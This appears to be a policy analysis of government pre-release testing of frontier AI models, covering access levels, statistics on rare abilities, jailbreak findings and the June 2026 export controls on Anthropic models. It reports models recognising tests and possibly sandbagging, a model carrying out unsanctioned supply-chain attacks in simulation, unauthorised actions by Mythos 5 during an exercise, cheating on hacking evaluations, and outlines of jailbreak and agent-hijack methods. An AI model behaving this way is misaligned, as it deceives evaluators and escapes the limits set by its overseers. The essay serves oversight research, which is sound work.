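| AL1 | Black-box access, with the chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version and filters that the evaluator can turn off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, tools, statements about internal tests, and the design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
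| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals and the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or cases where the release decision depends on the results |

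At AL1, an evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance. At AL2, they can estimate the limits of a model's abilities more closely and test its safeguards with more realistic attacks. At AL3, they can also check the developer's claims against its own records and look for behaviour they would miss from questions and answers alone.

The levels are partly meant to clarify the EU Code, which calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. In the Code this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's, and they accept that others could read the Code differently. They also accept that companies may give more access than public records show.

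Charnock and colleagues inconsistently write that evaluators at AL1 get "minimal time" and set the requirement at 20 business days. If 20 business days is right, none of the government tests with a disclosed length reached even AL1. UK AISI still had token probabilities for Mythos 5, a form of AL2 access. So governments can have quite deep access to a model but very little time to use it, and readers can't tell which kind of access an institute had from a statement that it "tested" a model.

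The three parts can partly make up for one another. With token probabilities, for example, evaluators can get a reliable estimate from fewer runs, which saves some time. But extra documents help little if an evaluator has only three days to read them.

### The tested version and the released version

UK AISI tested the hacking ability of early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and used another pre-release checkpoint to study whether the model would work against its users. The choice of checkpoint can affect the result. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better on tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or independent work, so it used the highest score from any checkpoint. An outside evaluator with only one checkpoint can't do this, and that checkpoint may be weak in the area under test.

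Longer testing makes this problem worse, because the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to develop the tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the important ones on the final version, though this takes everyone more time.

Safeguards also change, so a report on them may go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's private testers, had found a jailbreak for an earlier version of the hacking filters and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic revised a different set of filters, which limit the model's use in building rival AI systems.

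### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour is only informative if the model acts as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Test results can mislead even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may have learned that certain artificial situations call for caution.

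UK AISI measured how well Mythos 5 could tell transcripts of real use from artificial copies. It gave the model pairs of transcripts, one of each kind, and asked which was which. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Mythos 5 reached 84%, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Opus 4.7.

Yet in a test of whether it would sabotage safety research, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. UK AISI attributes this mainly to new methods for making tests realistic, which relied on token probabilities from Anthropic. The same methods barely reduced the model's ability to spot a test when asked. Apparently, a model may not mention a test even when it is able to spot one, so silence in its chain of thought doesn't prove that the test fooled it. UK AISI concluded that it could not be confident that good test results reflected how the model behaves in real use.

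thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had predicted this combination, expecting later models to get better at recognising tests and to say so less often. Anthropic was less worried about Mythos 5, and thought it unlikely that test recognition had significantly undermined its overall conclusions. It had better tools for judging this than an outsider with black-box access. It could suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changed, which requires access to the internals.

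### How a rare ability escapes notice

Even a model that treats every test as real can appear safer than it is, through plain bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It fails each one with probability 0.98, so the probability of 50 failures in a row is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An evaluator who makes 50 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs enough attempts, n, to bring the probability of total failure down to 5%:

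0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The evaluator therefore needs 149 attempts. If each attempt took a day and the evaluator could run ten at once, the testing would take 15 days, about twice as long as CAISI had with Opus 4.6.

By the same calculation, an evaluator who sees 50 failures in a row can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 6%. After ten failures, the limit is about 26%. UK AISI has reported results from ten attempts at some of its longest hacking exercises, in which a model must get through a simulated company network. Ten attempts can show that a model often succeeds, but they are too few to show that it almost never does.

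A 2% success rate could still be dangerous. A criminal who can make 149 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that failed attempts use few resources and don't alert anyone.

Extra attempts don't fix every problem, though. Better instructions, tools or a larger computing budget might raise the 2% figure. UK AISI said of its hacking exercises that letting the model generate more text would probably improve its performance. More attempts also won't reveal an ability that the model consistently hides.

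### What outsiders can't learn

The public usually sees a summary of a government test, often in the developer's own system card. Several important things remain hidden:

- The full agreements. Outsiders can't check the exact terms of CAISI's agreements with developers, such as how much notice a company must give or who controls publication.
- Classified results. CAISI and other government bodies tested whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts "in a national security context". The system card's section on this work is two sentences long and gives no result.
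- Passages that developers remove from reports. Anthropic took many of its measurements of how much AI was speeding up its research out of the public version of its August 2026 risk report. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 also drew on a source that METR said it couldn't disclose.
- Whether the developer followed any advice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". From this sentence, a reader can't tell what CAISI tried, what reservations it had or whether it asked for changes.

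Secrecy also limits what developers know. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and what help they would need, partly because access to information is restricted. Officials may have that knowledge but be unable to share it, and they know less about the model than its developer does.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' most serious concern is security. The helpful-only version that an evaluator needs and a list of working jailbreaks would both be very useful to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by outside evaluators are unlikely but could do real harm. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally pass one company's knowledge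 to another.

Staff time is a more ordinary obstacle. Company employees have to set up the evaluators' access, keep it secure and answer questions, often just before a launch, when they are busiest. A longer test may also delay the release.

Most of the remedies that Charnock and colleagues propose come from other industries:

- The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators examine some internals through a controlled connection.
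- Evaluators can use temporary accounts that show only what they need, while the system keeps a record of what they do.
- Companies can show the most sensitive documents in a secure room, after background checks and under confidentiality agreements.
- A common standard for access would cut the time spent negotiating, and a single contact person could coordinate each test.

More advanced methods would let an evaluator run calculations on a model or its data without seeing either directly. These methods still need to become more efficient and easier to use, and some require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

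Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, and developers have already provided most of its parts at one time or another. Their argument that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is weaker. They point out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, but a company may be happy to offer a week of limited access and still find four weeks of deep access too burdensome. The controls they recommend also do far more to protect information than to save staff time, and some would take up more staff time.

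## Does early access improve oversight?

Early access to AI models has helped developers fix specific weaknesses in their safeguards and governments keep up with rapid advances in AI hacking. There is much less evidence that early access affects whether or when a company releases a model. None of the main published reports on government tests mentions a delayed release. The US government did hold back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, but through export controls and a White House request.

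The argument for early access has four premises:

- Developers know more about their unreleased models than governments do.
- Governments have expertise that developers lack, some of it classified.
- Finding a danger before release leaves time to act.
- Someone does act on it.

The argument that early access improves oversight assumes that it gives officials more time, that they have special expertise, and that someone acts on their findings. If officials had no special expertise, they could leave the testing to private firms. If nobody acted on the findings, early tests would give governments a better record of harm but would not prevent it. The Congressional Research Service tentatively supports the point about time, writing that a review before release "may increase the potential for earlier detection" of vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model.

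### Do developers know more?

Developers start with more knowledge than government testers because they have the training data, the internal test results and the model itself. A government test may not reveal anything that the developer's own account leaves out.

The case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that early access can improve oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a result from 28 September showing that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach victims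 through software they already trust.

Both findings can be true, since the tests put the model in different situations. But anyone who read only OpenAI's overview would have viewed the model too favourably. The overview mentions external jailbreak testing but gives no results from a government. UK AISI published its finding 25 days after the launch, so the case is good evidence for independent testing but not for testing before release.

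### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, US AISI (CAISI's name at the time) and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both models are now very old, but the reports on them are still among the most detailed that either government has published.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, the software ran it in an isolated environment, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or reached a limit. Staff first tried a smaller set of tasks and fixed any faults in their instructions or software, because such faults can make a model look less able than it is.

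| Test | Model | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 64% |
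| UK AISI: general reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 35% |
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | o1 | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | o1 | 46% | 46% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | o1 | 79% | 90% |

Many of these gaps are small. In the American hacking test, Sonnet trailed the best comparison model by the equivalent of one task out of 40. For o1's hacking scores, the testers counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

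US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also covers biology and safeguards. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in most areas. With specialist software from US AISI, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. US AISI got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and UK AISI also got past them routinely.

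The institutes told Anthropic about their initial findings before Sonnet came out on 22 October 2024, and published them four weeks later. They don't mention any change that Anthropic made in response, so the most worrying finding apparently had no effect on the release. Going ahead with the release may have been reasonable, because earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems and Sonnet was not yet very capable at hacking.

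The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version, and it had trouble using tools. The testers partly worked around the tool problem, but a better-tuned version might have scored higher. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release on 5 December, and again reported no change or delay.

### What do officials know that companies don't?

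The case for government expertise is strongest for nuclear weapons, because states classify much of what a tester would need to know. Anthropic worked on this kind of testing with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what dangerous information the models might give. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier that screens conversations.

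Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts and ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

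These figures are better evidence about missed threats than about false alarms. If the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and it was wrong on 3.8% of all prompts, then nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In real use, almost all conversations are harmless. When Anthropic ran it on some real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and a second system that looks at several flagged conversations together cleared them.

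Even so, Anthropic gained a safeguard it could hardly have built alone, and the company does not mention delaying a release to wait for it. Officials have also contributed expertise in smaller ways. During the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

The case for early access is weaker for hacking in general, since companies can hire skilled hackers themselves. But government teams have found flaws that the companies' own tests missed.

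### Did developers fix what the testers found?

The best evidence that developers act on findings comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its staff then combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and under certain circumstances could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

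CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system worked, but the team attacked the product after release. The flaws it found were therefore already in a public product. Early access probably made the later work faster, but it didn't prevent users from being exposed to the flaws.

In the second project, UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 looking for ways past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sought universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July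 and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI mentions no delay to either.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing an attack, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

Government testers also led Anthropic to redesign part of its defences. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the company's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found one jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic also patched or improved its defences against several other methods. The testers found some weaknesses before deployment and others after,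 and Anthropic does not mention postponing a launch.

Companies have an interest in describing this work as a success, and the governments provide only limited confirmation. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. But both companies also admitted some embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible than a general statement of thanks would be.

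The accounts support continuing access more strongly than a single test before launch. OpenAI says that continuing work can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". A tester who has worked with a system for months knows its design and can check whether the latest fix worked.

These repairs also have limits. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, although some were much harder to jailbreak than others. For certain kinds of harmful request, the effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

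### Does early knowledge leave time to act?

Developers can fix a faulty filter in a day, but defending against a model that can hack takes far longer than a typical testing window, because other organisations have to update their software, tighten access to their networks and watch for attacks.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how early access can improve oversight. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported two kinds of test, one of which required the model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

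The second kind used a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to complete a whole attack. UK AISI's range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

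Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the model had not solved Cooling Tower before. A government that had tested only the first checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

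UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* places these results in a longer trend. UK AISI estimates how long a hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the strongest models well.

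The results may not be a reliable forecast of real attacks, because the ranges had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so interpreting a score may require checking how the model got it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks.

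Governments and companies used the time. UK AISI advised organisations to keep up with security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The model also found weaknesses in highly secure US government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to an anonymous official cited in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

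But most of this time came from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model and from the lag before other developers caught up, not from the government test. Anthropic attributed its decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities", and UK AISI doesn't claim any part in it. UK AISI has found that leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, perform about as well at hacking as closed models that came out four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, defenders had until some time between August and November 2026, when a similar open model would come out. An extra week of testing before the announcement would have made little difference by comparison.

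GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had similar test results, but their developers made different release decisions. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview had, and OpenAI launched it in April 2026. The companies may have had good reasons for deciding differently, such as different safeguards.

System cards rarely help readers tell whether a test result mattered. The system cards for recent Claude models reported more about UK AISI's methods and findings than about any changes that followed.

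### What can a government learn without special access?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took the opposite approach in spring 2026 and tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. It published the results on 18 November.

The GAO chose four widely used American services and randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an attack with explosives meant to kill many people, and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. All four services refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk. They assembled plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked what they safely could through research, surveillance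 and experts. They judged the plans "largely viable".

The GAO did not publish its prompts or methods, or reveal which service gave which answers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes Kevin Walsh of the GAO, who concluded that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them." One company said that, of the answers to more than 300 of the GAO's prompts, a third were harmless, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

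The results are less clear about how much the chatbots would help an attacker. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not compared the chatbots' answers with what a person could find without AI. The GAO agreed that this comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the services with each other. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some answers contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.

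All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Both points are fair, but a test of an old model is still good evidence of the risk to the public while that model was in use.

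The GAO's work shows that governments don't need early access to find out whether public safeguards fail. Developers also can't prepare for a covert test as they can for a cooperative one, so investigators see what an ordinary user would. The GAO got past OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards even though both companies had been working with government testers for well over a year.

Covert testing is much worse than coordinated testing at getting problems fixed. The companies had already released the models, and about half a year passed between the tests and the public report. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes an October letter in which Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. When CAISI worked directly with OpenAI, the company fixed the problems CAISI reported in a day. A covert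 tester also can't switch off the filters to measure what a model can do without them, so it would learn little about how dangerous the model would be if someone stole its weights.

Governments could sensibly use both cooperative and covert tests. Cooperative tests can reveal weaknesses that developers can fix before release, and occasional covert tests can check whether the fixes work in the version the public uses.

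### How much is a test worth?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on someone acting on the results. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, which would cause a loss of 100 if the developer released the model unchanged. A test catches the flaw 60% of the time and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Running the test causes a loss of 1. Acting on an alarm delays the release, which causes a loss of 2, but it prevents the loss of 100 if the flaw is real.

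The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. If the developer always acts on alarms, the value of the test is:

(0.03 × 100) − (0.125 × 2) − 1 = 3 − 0.25 − 1 = 1.75

If the developer acts only 30% of the time, the benefits and the delays both shrink, but the test costs just as much:

0.30 × (3 − 0.25) − 1 ≈ −0.2

The test breaks even when the developer acts on about 36% of its alarms. If the developer acts on every alarm, a test that catches only a quarter of serious flaws roughly breaks even, so a moderately good test that developers act on is better than an excellent one they ignore.

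Under the same assumptions, a developer might have a financial reason to ignore an alarm. Only 24% of alarms are correct (0.03 / 0.125), so acting on one avoids an expected loss of 24 at a cost of 2, which is well worth it for society. But if most of the loss would fall on other people, a developer that expects to bear less than about 8% of it (2 / 24) would save money by ignoring the alarm and releasing on time.

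This fits the published record fairly well. Developers have readily fixed weaknesses that were easy to fix, and a repair that takes one business day hardly delays anything. The voluntary system would face a much harder test if a government tester advised a developer to postpone a major launch for several weeks, and these reports don't include an example of that.

The calculation leaves out some effects of testing. Testers learn methods that they can use on the next model, which makes a test more valuable. Testing can also cause accidents, and the calculation should include that risk. The 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI disclosed in 2026 all occurred in ten of the 122 runs of one hacking exercise, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later changed the security of its evaluations.

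### Does testing reassure the public without constraining anyone?

Critics can still argue that voluntary testing does more for a company's image than for safety. The company can say that the government tested its model, but it keeps full control over the release. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety*, expected that an agency's "stamp of approval" would help with public trust and that OpenAI would not want its competitors to get one first.

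Companies do use government tests in this way, as Anthropic did when it publicised CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards.

Misplaced reassurance can outweigh the benefit of a test. In the example above, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 2.3% but does not rule one out. Suppose customers and officials treat a clean result as proof of safety and relax their own precautions, so that a missed flaw causes a loss of 200 instead of 100. The chance of a missed flaw is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, so the expected loss rises by 2. The test is then worth −0.25, even if the developer acts on every alarm.

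Defenders of testing can reply that the institutes don't approve models and say so plainly. In their technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that their results don't indicate whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They also expected real users to find ways past the safeguards that a short test had missed. But most people will never read a technical report, and are more likely to see a headline or a company's announcement.

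Testing has changed products even though nobody could force the developers to act. The 2025 repairs made widely used systems safer, and UK AISI's experts found them much harder to attack. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that testing achieves nothing. It is more convincing about expensive decisions, such as holding back a profitable model.

Testing can also pressure companies through publicity. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's investigation and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, responded to it by promising early hearings on AI safety. This pressure depends on publication, which governments may not allow. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST never published the report, reportedly to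 avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Company representatives attended the exercise and may have learned from it, but the public and other developers didn't get the findings.

Governments could answer much of the objection without new powers. After each test, the evaluator could publish how long it had, which version it tested, what it advised and what the developer did about it, leaving out dangerous details. British MPs asked for most of this in May 2024. Such a record would be good publicity for developers if they usually follow the advice, and would give the public a reason to stop treating a government test as reassurance if they don't.

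## What happened when the US government restricted two companies' models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. The restrictions showed that the government could hold back a model without a licensing law.

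### From launch to shutdown

The events of 12 June had more than one cause, because Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other when Fable 5 came out. They had fallen out over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and then over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Officials considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic cut off the firm's access, according to Duncan (2026) in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. The NSA was still pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan (2026) cite in *The week that changed AI*.

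Anthropic launched both models on 9 June, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

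Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports two differing accounts of the next day, 12 June. An administration official said officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time and was told to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers, though its older models stayed available.

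### How a rule on foreign nationals took the models offline everywhere

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He warned of criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

The restriction could apply to users inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Releasing controlled technology on American soil to a foreign national, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick treated access to the models as an export in his letter, which on its face barred both an American from using Fable 5 in Paris and a French visitor from using it in Chicago.

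The order did not literally require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no other quick way to be sure of complying. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It might have been able to block most users abroad by their internet addresses, but an address doesn't show a user's citizenship. Business customers posed the same problem, since many of them employ foreign nationals.

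Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he also wrote that it could make it much harder for American AI companies to recruit foreign talent in the long run.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. They also said the company had dismissed their concerns, even though they had made clear that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company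 had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, defended the intervention. According to Fortune (2026) and Rozenshtein, he said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained more broadly that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic countered that the government had explicitly approved the launch.

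Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In Amazon's report, the model identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. This is the right comparison because it measures what the jailbreak added to an attacker's existing options. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests cover only the technique in Amazon's report. They can't rule out officials' claim that other companies unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5.

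Many security experts sided with Anthropic. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. More than 100 people signed it, including experts from Adobe and Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. They made three main arguments:

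- The jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which SC Media reports they did not consider an offensive capability.
- Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many signatories regularly used other models for such work.
- Chinese models were only months behind, so taking the best tools away from American defenders without a good reason was dangerous.

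The second argument weakens the third. If other models were nearly as good, attackers gained little from Fable 5, but defenders also lost little when it went offline. The second argument also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The letter is most convincing on the jailbreak, where its signatories and Anthropic agreed.

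The two sides also seem to have had different standards in mind. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic thought this was probably impossible for any developer and said this standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It aimed instead to make serious jailbreaks hard to find and to catch people who used them. Anthropic had published this view when it launched Fable 5, so the government could have raised the disagreement before the launch.

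### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within days, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done and whether Anthropic's models differed from other companies' tools. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), said the order appeared to be a "significant new application" of export controls.

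On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the restrictions on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical American infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted Fable 5's filters, which had to withstand misuse by anyone who signed up.

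Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

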